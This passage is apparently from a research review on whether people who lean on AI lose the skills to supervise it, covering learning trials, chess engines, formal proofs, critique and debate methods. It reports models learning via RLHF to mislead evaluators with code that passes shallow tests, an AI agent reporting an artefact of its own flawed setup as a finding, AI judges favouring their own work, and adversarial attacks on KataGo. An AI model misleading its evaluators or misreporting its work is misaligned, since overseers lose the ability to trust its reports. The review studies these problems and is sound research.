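The quiz covered finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out writing code because AI can easily correct syntax mistakes. The gap between the groups was largest on finding errors and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so it is less certain than the overall result, but screen recordings suggest a reason for it. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Some errors came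 from misunderstanding Trio itself, such as starting a job without telling the program to wait for it. To fix these, participants had to work out how the library handles jobs, which the quiz then tested.

Finding errors is the skill a supervisor of AI-written code needs most. A reviewer doesn't need to be able to write the code, but one who cannot tell that it is wrong, or why it fails, will approve bad code along with good. AI that is usually right also gives learners fewer errors to practise on, as chess computers did. The quiz may understate how hard supervision is, because someone answering a question about errors usually knows there is an error to find.

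### Different ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin also sorted the people who had AI by how they used it:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
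| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people who used the AI to understand the work averaged about 69 per cent, almost the same as the group without AI. The 12 who had it do the coding or debugging averaged about 33 per cent. The lowest scorers relied on the AI to find and fix their errors, which is the skill a supervisor needs. Retyping the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference.

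These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant. Keener or quicker learners may have asked better questions and might have scored well anyway. Self-selection does not affect the comparison between having AI and not having it, because Shen and Tamkin assigned people to those conditions at random.

Programming tools have also changed since the experiment. A programmer has to think about what to ask a chat assistant, and some participants spent several minutes composing a single question. Coding agents need much less from the user. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, but did not test this.

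### Giving up sooner

A person who learns less from one task could make up for it on the next if they are willing to struggle with it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, examined whether AI reduces that willingness. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments and analysed the results from 1,058 of them.

In the first experiment, participants solved 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, but there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers took skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

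The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The results for the last three problems were:

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

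The gap in the first experiment is probably inflated. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left a stronger comparison group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before any of them had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. The effect on unaided work with fractions therefore looks real but modest, and the evidence on persistence is mixed.

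It is also unclear what the experiments measured. The sessions took about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget how to add fractions. The people without AI had just practised on a series of similar problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many of the AI users had practised on none. That could explain why the AI users solved fewer problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI users might also give up sooner because they may find unaided work unusually slow and tiring after getting instant answers, and because they never discover what they can do without struggling through problems. A simpler possibility is that they were annoyed at losing a helpful tool. In the second experiment the comparison group lost a sidebar too, but it held only solutions they had already seen.

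As with the programmers, results varied with how people used the AI. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those who had it said they mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. The few who had AI but said they did not use it solved 89 per cent. Having AI without using it is unlikely to improve anyone's skill with fractions, so this last result suggests that the groups differed in ability or motivation from the start, even though they had done about equally well on the three easy problems beforehand.

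### A chatbot and a tutor in school mathematics

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned different kinds of AI in a trial involving nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. The paper appeared in PNAS in 2025. According to an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the practice sessions covered about 15 per cent of the mathematics curriculum in each of three grades.

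One group practised with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Another used the same model with input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. A third had only a textbook and notes. All three then took an exam without AI.

| Group | Practice grades, compared with textbook group | Exam grades, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
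| Restricted tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The restricted tutor largely prevented the harm, but it did not make students better at mathematics than a textbook did. Practice grades were a misleading guide to unaided skill, since the textbook group scored far below the tutor group in practice and lowest overall, yet tied with it for the best exam results.

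Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned. Beginners are often overconfident without AI as well. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which at least 95 per cent of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients. AI may make this overconfidence worse, because good grades on practice work seem to confirm it.

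### When AI tutoring helps

Other trials have found that people learn more with AI. In an undergraduate physics course at Harvard, Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class, in which students work on problems together. According to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, students learned more in less time with the tutor. Miller described the course as already "very, very well taught" in the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), so the class was a demanding comparison.

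*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 2024 trial in which 274 people worked on mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Scores rose by 17 per cent with ChatGPT's help and by about 2 per cent with no help. There was no clear difference between ChatGPT's help and the human tutors' help.

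AI can also coach physical skills. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviewed three trials with 281 medical students who had never done surgery. One found no significant difference between AI and human tutors, and another found that students did better with AI. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (June 2026) pooled such trials and found AI and human tutors equal on one measure of performance and AI slightly ahead on another. That advantage comes mostly from one study with serious flaws, and students found the AI more distracting.

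The main difference from the harmful cases is that the learners did the work themselves. A surgical coach comments while the student operates, so the student cannot hand over the operation. The Harvard researchers tailored their tutor to the course. The ordinary chatbot in Turkey and the assistant in the Trio experiment would do the task when asked. Chess computers left their users to find every move, and Yao compares them to AI that supports practice instead of replacing it.

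The trials also differed in what the AI replaced. At Harvard, it replaced a lesson on difficult material that was new to both groups, while the AI that harmed learning replaced students' own practice. Beginners need someone to explain a new topic, and AI can do that well. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a related finding from educational psychology, the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance helps learners who lack a framework for the subject but can become redundant or disruptive once they have one.

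How much learners benefit from AI also depends on how well they manage their own learning. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?* combined 29 experiments and found a moderately large average benefit of 0.61 standard deviations. The benefit was 0.86 for students who managed their learning well and 0.28 for those who did not. These averages are evidence against never-skilling only to the extent that students took the tests without AI, since otherwise they measure assisted performance.

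### From an hour to a career

Becoming an expert takes years, but the experiments on programmers and online volunteers lasted about an hour or less, with tests immediately afterwards. A programmer who learned little about Trio in one sitting might catch up the next time they used it, or small losses might accumulate if every task went the same way. Cash, Kelly and colleagues, in *Is AI making us stupid?*, expect people who leave practice to AI to miss out on the particular skill, but think basic abilities such as working memory and attention are more resilient. If so, people who never learned a skill could still learn it later, as long as someone could teach them.

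*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* describes one of a few longer studies, in which 32 undergraduates spent ten weeks learning React, a tool for building web pages. Students who relied more on AI acquired less skill. This is only a correlation, and struggling students may have turned to AI more often.

Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. The lawyers wrote better drafts with AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not, but junior lawyers on average did not. Juniors who had used AI were more likely than other juniors to do either well or poorly. Autor and colleagues think that some juniors learned faster with AI while others let it replace their learning. Never-skilling can therefore occur in part of a group even when the average effect is zero, and the people affected may be hard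 to identify while everyone still has the AI.

Workers sometimes keep what they learn from AI. In a call-centre study that Yao also cites, staff who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before getting it. The assistant had helped them, but they had always dealt with the customers themselves.

The longest record comes from competitive programming, where Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The data didn't directly show who used AI, so Yao inferred it from signs such as solving more practice problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed this pattern more strongly by one standard deviation gained about 18 fewer rating points, a shortfall equal to 6 per cent of the average gain. Yao found no clear effect among users who had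 also qualified for elite contests that ban AI.

Among people who began in the AI era and reached the university contest, those whose practice had shifted further towards this pattern were on teams that scored *higher* without AI, although the link narrowly missed statistical significance. Yao suggests that the AI-free qualifying rounds let through people who had used AI to support their practice and kept out those who had used AI to replace it.

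That explanation is plausible but uncertain. Anyone who improves will solve more problems at the first attempt, with or without AI. Yao found a weaker link among people who had started before AI tools arrived, which suggests that improvement is not the whole explanation. The shift in how people practised also did not closely match the release dates of either GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, or ChatGPT. Codeforces does not supervise its contests, so its ratings may partly measure how well people compete with AI.

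## How a person can judge a system that is better than they are

Losing a skill, or never learning it, makes someone a worse supervisor only if judging an answer takes the same skill as producing one, and judging often takes less. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed sudoku, including people who couldn't have solved it. How much skill a reviewer needs depends on how they check. They can redo the work, wait to see how it turns out, verify a proof that it is right, or follow the argument for it.

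### Redoing the work

Redoing the work is the most demanding check, because the reviewer has to be able to do everything the AI did. It also becomes less informative as the AI's lead over the reviewer grows. Suppose an AI answers 99 per cent of questions correctly and a reviewer 90 per cent, and that their errors are unrelated except that they never give the same wrong answer. Out of 1,000 questions, they will disagree on 109, and the AI will be right on 99 of those. All ten of the AI's errors are among the 109, but the reviewer needs some other way to find them. If the reviewer's accuracy falls to 70 per cent, the same ten errors are among 307 disagreements.

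The check is stronger when experts reach the same answer in a different way. A recent example concerns how quickly two square matrices, which are tables of numbers with n rows and n columns, can be multiplied. The obvious method takes about n³ steps. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach, and by 2024 mathematicians had shown that it is at most about 2.371. On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that Rafael Pass then found an independent proof and that other researchers extended the result to every number system of the relevant kind. Two different proofs are unlikely to contain mistakes that lead to the same wrong number. But very few people could have done this work, and those who did knew in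 advance which answer to aim for.

### Observing the outcome

Judging by results takes the least knowledge of the subject. Someone who cannot program can still time two versions of a program and see which is faster. But the reviewer has to choose the right thing to measure, and be able to wait for the result and tolerate a bad one. Results therefore can't be the only check on a bridge design or an irreversible medical decision.

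Good average results can also hide a serious weakness, as they did for the poker programs whose match records looked alike. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go engine KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played so badly in general that amateurs could beat it.

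An attacking program needed more than a million games to find a weakness in the Go program KataGo. It let KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo did not react to the danger of capture until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacking program's games and learned the method. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that he had won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

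This is encouraging for supervision because a person far weaker than the system could understand and exploit its flaw once another program had found it. The flaw was also easy to confirm, since the captured stones came off the board. But Pelrine was already a good player, and a beginner would probably have struggled to set up the ring.

Fixing the flaw proved much harder than demonstrating it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each time training a new attacker against the defended program:

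| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions containing the trick | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the attacks the researchers already knew about, but new attacks still succeeded, and most of these were variations on the same ring. A reviewer who tested the repaired program only against the original attack could therefore have wrongly declared it safe.

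### Verifying a proof

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a computer can check each one. Lean, a widely used program for checking such proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. A person can rely on the proof without being able to come up with it or even read it, but they have to know what it proves.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a 111-page paper, written by one of its models, which proved that no method can beat an exponent of 9/4. Together with the October result, this makes the exponent exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. OpenAI also published a Lean proof of the exponent, with the statement in a short separate file. The tool Comparator can check that the long proof establishes exactly that statement.

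Maier read the file to check whether its definitions match what the paper describes. The file defines a program as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each as one operation, and requires the program to give the exact product of the two matrices. It then defines the exponent by how this count grows with n. Any of these definitions could have been wrong. If the file had accidentally counted only additions, for example, Lean would have accepted a correct proof about the wrong quantity.

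Maier found that the paper's main theorem covers programs that also use division, while the formal statement does not. To judge whether this matters, a reader has to know that Volker Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions without changing the exponent, at least over infinite number systems. The formal check also leaves out the paper's exact minimum number of operations for each size of matrix. So the Lean proof settles the exponent, but it does not verify everything in the paper.

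Rerunning the check requires less understanding of the mathematics. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of all 592 parts of the Lean proof, which passed two separately written checking programs. This guards against a faulty checker or a hidden assumption, but it can't reveal a wrong definition, because both programs would check the same one.

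The alternative is for people to find mistakes by reading. In October OpenAI withdrew three papers in algebraic geometry from the same collection after someone found a sign error. None of the three had a formal proof. Any student can recognise a plus written for a minus when someone points to it, but the slip is easy to miss in a long paper.

A proof can be correct without anyone having noticed why it matters. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New Scientist report that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found a second major result inside the 9/4 paper. The result is a lower bound on the size of circuits that decide whether all the items in a list are different. Previous bounds grew only in proportion to the length of the list, and the new one grows faster. OpenAI had not pointed this out, but Zamir and Williams noticed it because they knew what researchers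 had been trying to prove since the 1970s.

### Following an argument

Most work has no formal proof, so the reviewer has to read the reasoning and decide whether it is sound. This usually takes less skill than producing the reasoning. Chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines could often explain a plan they had failed to find. But the reviewer still needs to know enough to notice a weak or missing step.

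How much expertise a person needs to judge a result depends partly on how clearly it is written. Zamir called the November paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated". Shpilka (2026), *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, explains the October proof for human readers and appeared less than four weeks after the original. An exposition like this lets many less specialised readers judge the result, but they depend on the expert who wrote it to have included everything that matters.

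Experts also have to work out what a correct result means in practice. In November 2026 Anthropic shared several AI-generated results on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. The most striking was a quantum algorithm that attacks some structured lattices, which are the basis of current American standards. Its running time grows far more slowly than exponentially with problem size. A reader who followed the mathematics but did not know the standards could easily have concluded that they were broken.

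CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, explains why the attack does not threaten the lattice standards. The attack gains its advantage as each component of the lattice gets larger, but the standards fix that size at 256 and increase security by adding more components. Even against the smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which is much more than known attacks that were already impractical.

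The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would need, so part of its judgement of AI work rested on other AI work. An arithmetic error would hardly matter, because correcting an estimate that was a billion times too high would take only about 30 off a base-2 exponent of more than 1,000. It would matter more if the models had missed a much better version of the attack, and the panel expects the attack to improve.

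Anthropic also said that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that systems based on them are secure. But when a search finds nothing, people have no argument to check. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard the AI looked and whether the company reports this accurately. So the panel asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems they failed to break, and how much effort they spent on each.

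### Grading ordinary work by hand

Few professionals produce theorems, so the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own everyday tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its staff graded the results by hand, using the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best models met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it.

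*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, in which people graded work by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable scored 82 per cent and Astra scored 65 per cent, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. The scores come from a fairly small set of tasks at one organisation, and another employer might have ranked the models differently. Still, the graders could see differences that benchmarks had missed, since benchmarks mostly consist of questions that a computer can mark.

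Some of the faults were easy to see. An earlier Fable model crammed so much into a chart that it was hard to read. Spotting other faults required experience of doing the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce. As a result, 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, and Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who has run such experiments would suspect the limit immediately, but a newcomer reading the write-up would have no particular reason to doubt the finding.

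Reviewers who cannot follow the argument tend to rely on signs that are easier to check. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as evidence of accuracy. Experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are often reasonable, but they fail when the tests are incomplete or the agent departs from its plan, which is when the reviewer was supposed to help.

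### Teams of people and chess engines

If judging a machine depends on skill at the task, the best chess players should also be the best at working with an engine. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (2023) on 112 players who took part in both ordinary tournaments and tournaments with engines up to 2017. In "centaur" games, both players could consult an engine at any time. In engine games, the engines played alone, and people only chose the engines, adjusted their settings and prepared their databases.

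In ordinary games, an extra 183 Elo points, one standard deviation in this group, raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In centaur games, the same advantage had no detectable effect on winning and reduced losses only very slightly. A follow-up analysis found positive evidence that strength in ordinary games had no material effect on centaur results, so the lack of a detectable effect does not seem to be due to too little data.

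Some people were still better than others at working with engines. Krakowski and colleagues rated each player on past results in these events. Players rated one standard deviation higher were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. This ability was not clearly related to ordinary chess strength. Among engine-only players the relationship was slightly negative, though that could be chance.

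The gap between the players and their engines may explain part of this. The players' average rating was a little over 1,800 and the engines' was 3,155. The two rating scales are not quite comparable, but if they were, a player with that average rating would expect to score about one point in 2,400 games against such an engine. When the gap is that large, a somewhat stronger player may be no better at spotting the engine's mistakes. However, the result also held in the first few years of centaur chess. In 2005 the average centaur player was rated 2,462, and engines were weaker than they are now.

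The study is evidence against the idea that more skill at a task always makes a better supervisor. It does not show that a supervisor can do without the skill, because all of the players knew chess well. Winning is also an imperfect measure of supervision, because a player who always accepted the engine's moves would have done respectably without checking anything. Krakowski and colleagues looked for but could not find a single explanation of how people add value in engine tournaments, which would make that ability hard to teach.

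### Fewer errors, but less oversight

Better AI can make the results safer while the person checking them contributes almost nothing. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs from an AI, and later checks 1,000 from a better one after losing practice:

| | Wrong | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI, practised reviewer | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Better AI, weakened reviewer | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10% |

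Users are better off because 9 errors reach them instead of 20. The machine accounts for the whole improvement, just as automation made flights safer while pilots' skills declined. A reviewer who still caught 60 per cent of errors would have missed only 4. Part of the drop in the reviewer's catch rate might not reflect lost skill, since people also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

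For much routine work this is a good trade, and an employer might sensibly stop paying for the review. It is a bad trade if the errors that matter most do not become rarer along with the others. Suppose each AI makes one catastrophic error per 1,000 outputs, and the reviewer is as likely to catch it as any other error. Then 0.4 catastrophic errors per 1,000 outputs get through with the first AI, compared with 0.9 with the better one. That is more than double, even though the total number of errors has halved. To break even, the better AI would have to make fewer than half as many catastrophic errors as the first.

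Repeated errors are another exception. Many organisations use the same few models, so the same blind spot can appear in all of them. One person who notices it can warn everybody else, as the Go researchers did with KataGo. If three reviewers independently check work with the same flaw, and each has a 60 per cent chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one does is 94 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is 27 per cent. That figure would be lower still if the reviewers had all learned from the same AI.

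An employer who counts only the errors a reviewer catches can't tell how many the reviewer missed. If a reviewer catches one error in 1,000 outputs, the AI may have made only that one, or it may have made ten and the reviewer missed nine.

### Training on the approval of weak judges

The numbers in the table are for an AI whose errors are fixed. But developers also use people's approval to train models, so a weak judge can change which errors a model makes.

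Suppose a model can give either a correct answer or a wrong one, and training rewards whichever gets approved more often. A good judge approves the correct answer 95 per cent of the time and the wrong one 40 per cent of the time, so training strongly favours the correct answer. A weaker judge approves the correct answer just as often but the wrong one 90 per cent of the time, so training favours the correct answer only slightly. If the correct answer is complicated or unwelcome, and the weaker judge approves it only 85 per cent of the time, training favours the wrong one.

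*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings, made models better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 per cent on reading questions and 18 per cent on programming problems. Some of the trained model's programs passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try but failed more thorough ones. Evaluators had between three and ten minutes to judge each answer. They would probably have caught more errors with an hour, although real reviewers are often in a hurry too.

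People may also prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. Mitchell and colleagues cite work showing that flattering models agree with users more than other people would, and that users trust those models more. They also cite a study of real conversations with Claude in which users gave favourable ratings to exchanges that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. Training a model on those ratings would reward it for harmful exchanges like these.

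Training can also make answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, people working under a time limit found the solutions harder to check. When they also trained the model to write solutions that a much smaller model could recognise as correct, people became better at checking them. This is promising, but the training relied throughout on the known answers available in school mathematics.

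### Critiques

Scalable oversight tries to improve a person's judgments without making the person more expert. In the simplest version, a second AI, or another copy of the first, looks for faults in the answer and describes them. The person then only has to decide whether each fault is real. That should be much easier than finding it, just as the trick that beat KataGo was easier to recognise than to discover.

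In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues found that people noticed about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise computer code. The model caught more bugs than the code reviewers OpenAI paid, and on naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

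The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who used it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports. Their main contribution was rejecting bad criticisms, which required them to understand the code, so the critic had not made their expertise unnecessary.

The kind of help people get matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check factual claims with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence, which left them to judge the claim themselves. The study also found that combining the AI's ratings with human ones, based on the AI's confidence, gave better results than either alone.

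### Debate

A critic can be wrong, so it may help to have another AI answer it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a debate in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is trying to expose them.

Chess shows why this might help a weak judge. Suppose one system claims that White can force checkmate within 20 moves. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are roughly 10^59 possible continuations, too many for anyone to examine. But the other system can pick Black's best defence, the first can pick White's best reply, and so on until the end. The judge sees a single line of play and only has to recognise checkmate. If both systems play perfectly, the result shows whether the claim is true, which the judge could never have worked out alone.

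Debate can fail in two ways. If one debater is much stronger than the other, the result may reflect who argues better rather than who is right. Many arguments also don't end in something as easy for a judge to check as checkmate in chess. A dishonest debater can give a long argument that contains a subtle mistake, and an honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake and show it to the judge.

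Most experiments with human judges have used questions about a story that the debaters can see and the judge cannot. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that people chose the right one of two answers 88 per cent of the time after a debate between AI models, compared with 60 per cent for people who had neither the story nor a debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the debaters were human, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

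The gains are large, but the judges lacked information more than ability. They could have answered most of the questions themselves if they had read the story, and Khan and colleagues' system marked which quotations from it were genuine. A person judging superhuman work may have every relevant document and still not understand the work. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations, using weaker AI models as judges. The judges did clearly better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. On other tasks, including mathematics, the results were mixed.

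*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) reports an experiment with people who already had views of their own. They judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI systems or a discussion with one. Debate improved accuracy by 10 per cent overall, with a gain of 15.2 per cent for people with mainstream beliefs about the subject and 4.7 per cent for sceptics. It therefore helped more where people already had more accurate beliefs to compare the arguments with. AI judges given human-like personas were more accurate than the human judges, at 78.5 per cent against 70.1 per cent.

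### Replacing expertise or moving it

One reading of these experiments is that AI help can replace much of the expertise a supervisor would otherwise need. Non-experts judged questions they could not have answered alone, and an AI critic found bugs that paid reviewers had missed. On this view, it matters little if people lose the ability to find errors, as long as they can recognise an error when shown one. Better AI would also make better critics, so the help could improve as fast as the systems people have to judge.

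The opposing view is that this help only changes what expertise is needed for. Someone still has to know whether the critic's complaint is valid, whether the debaters were evenly matched, and whether both missed the same thing. In Epoch's November tests, Hong also found that models acting as judges preferred their own output to better human work. A critic with that bias would be least useful when reviewing a copy of itself.

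Research on teams of people and AI somewhat supports this second view. Margondai and colleagues discuss Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Losses were typical on tasks where the AI outperformed the person, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times. Most of the experiments used simple systems that predate current language models, and the results varied widely, so they are weak evidence of what a good critic could do today.

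The two views differ mainly on how often a flaw can be reduced to something a non-expert can confirm. In some work it nearly always can. A critic of a computer program can supply an input that makes it crash, and a critic of a legal brief can show that a cited case does not exist. The failed experiment at Epoch is a harder case. A critic could point out that the limit on text was too low, and another AI could reply that the limit was standard and the models should have been briefer. A person would need to know something about running experiments to settle that dispute, though less than they would need to notice the problem unprompted.

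The lattice results are even harder to judge, because what mattered was how the standards grow, and only specialists would have thought to ask about that. AI help will probably reduce the number of people who need deep expertise before it removes the need. The remaining experts would have a harder job than the reviewers they replaced, because they would have to judge the disputes that the critics and debaters could not settle and find the errors that all the AI systems had missed.

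## Training regimes that keep the ability to judge

If AI help leaves a few experts to settle the hardest disputes, those experts have to stay good at work that machines now do. Airlines, hospitals and airports keep people in practice in several ways. Some training regimes have people do the task without the machine, while others teach them to catch mistakes. Few of these regimes have been properly tested.

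### Switching the AI off

Bainbridge proposed that control-room operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift. The medical version is AI-off practice, in which doctors do some of their routine or simulated work with the system disabled. Van de Sande and colleagues recommended it in response to the Polish colonoscopy study, and they want hospitals to separately audit doctors' results with and without AI. In another letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov proposed AI-off sessions for trainees. They worry that doctors who use AI look for the boxes it draws on the screen instead of systematically searching the bowel wall for polyps.

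No trial seems to have tested practice with the AI switched off, but the Polish clinics came close by accident. Their system was off on some days, so doctors did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period (47 per cent) without AI, and detection still fell. If the fall was real deskilling, switching the AI off part of the time is not enough to prevent it. In the Japanese hospital, where half the rooms had no AI, the stronger doctors' unaided detection improved over three years. Neither study treated the unaided work as training, with a target and feedback on what the doctor had missed, and adding those might help.

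It is unclear whether sessions with the AI off are necessary. In the middle phase of the Norwegian trial, Pedersen and colleagues had doctors keep the AI on for the whole inspection, and the experienced doctors did about as well after that phase as before it. But they had worked with the AI for only a matter of months.

AI-off days would have done no measurable harm to the experienced doctors' patients, since those doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. AI did help the less experienced doctors, who in 100 colonoscopies without it would find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in about eight fewer patients. Practising without AI may therefore do the most harm to the patients of the doctors who most need the practice.

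### Flying by hand

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage hand flying when conditions allow, after seeing an increase in manual handling errors. The guidance does not require pilots to switch off the autopilot.

The binding rules cover only part of the skill. American and European airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, but the autopilot may have flown nearly everything in between. They also have to pass regular simulator checks. In Europe, these take place every six months and include flying an approach by hand with one engine out. Since 2019, American airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed readings and to recover from a full stall, the two problems the Air France crew failed to handle.

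Simulators let pilots rehearse failures that would be too dangerous to stage in the air. But passing a check is weak evidence of skill, as Ebbatson's results showed. Pilots also know roughly what a check will contain, and rehearsing puzzling instrument readings did not help the pilots Casner studied. Simulator time is expensive, and some pilots avoid hand flying with passengers on board because it adds a small risk.

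Research on skill decay gives only rough guidance on how often people need to practise. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined the results of 53 articles and found that people lose more skill the longer they go without practice, and that they lose more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Anderson and colleagues (2019) compared schedules on which health workers practised resuscitation. After a year, 58 per cent of those who practised monthly performed excellently, compared with 26 per cent of those who practised every three months and 15 per cent of those who practised once a year.

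Resuscitation is a short physical routine, so these intervals may not suit other work. There seems to be no comparable experiment on reading mammograms or reviewing code. An employer could find a suitable interval by testing people after gaps of different lengths.

### Answering before seeing the AI

A less drastic regime shows people the AI's answer only after they have recorded their own, which they may then change. This gives them unaided practice on every case and leaves a record of how well they do alone. It may also make them less likely to accept bad advice, because they have already formed a view. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that techniques that force people to think before accepting advice could counter over-reliance in colonoscopy.

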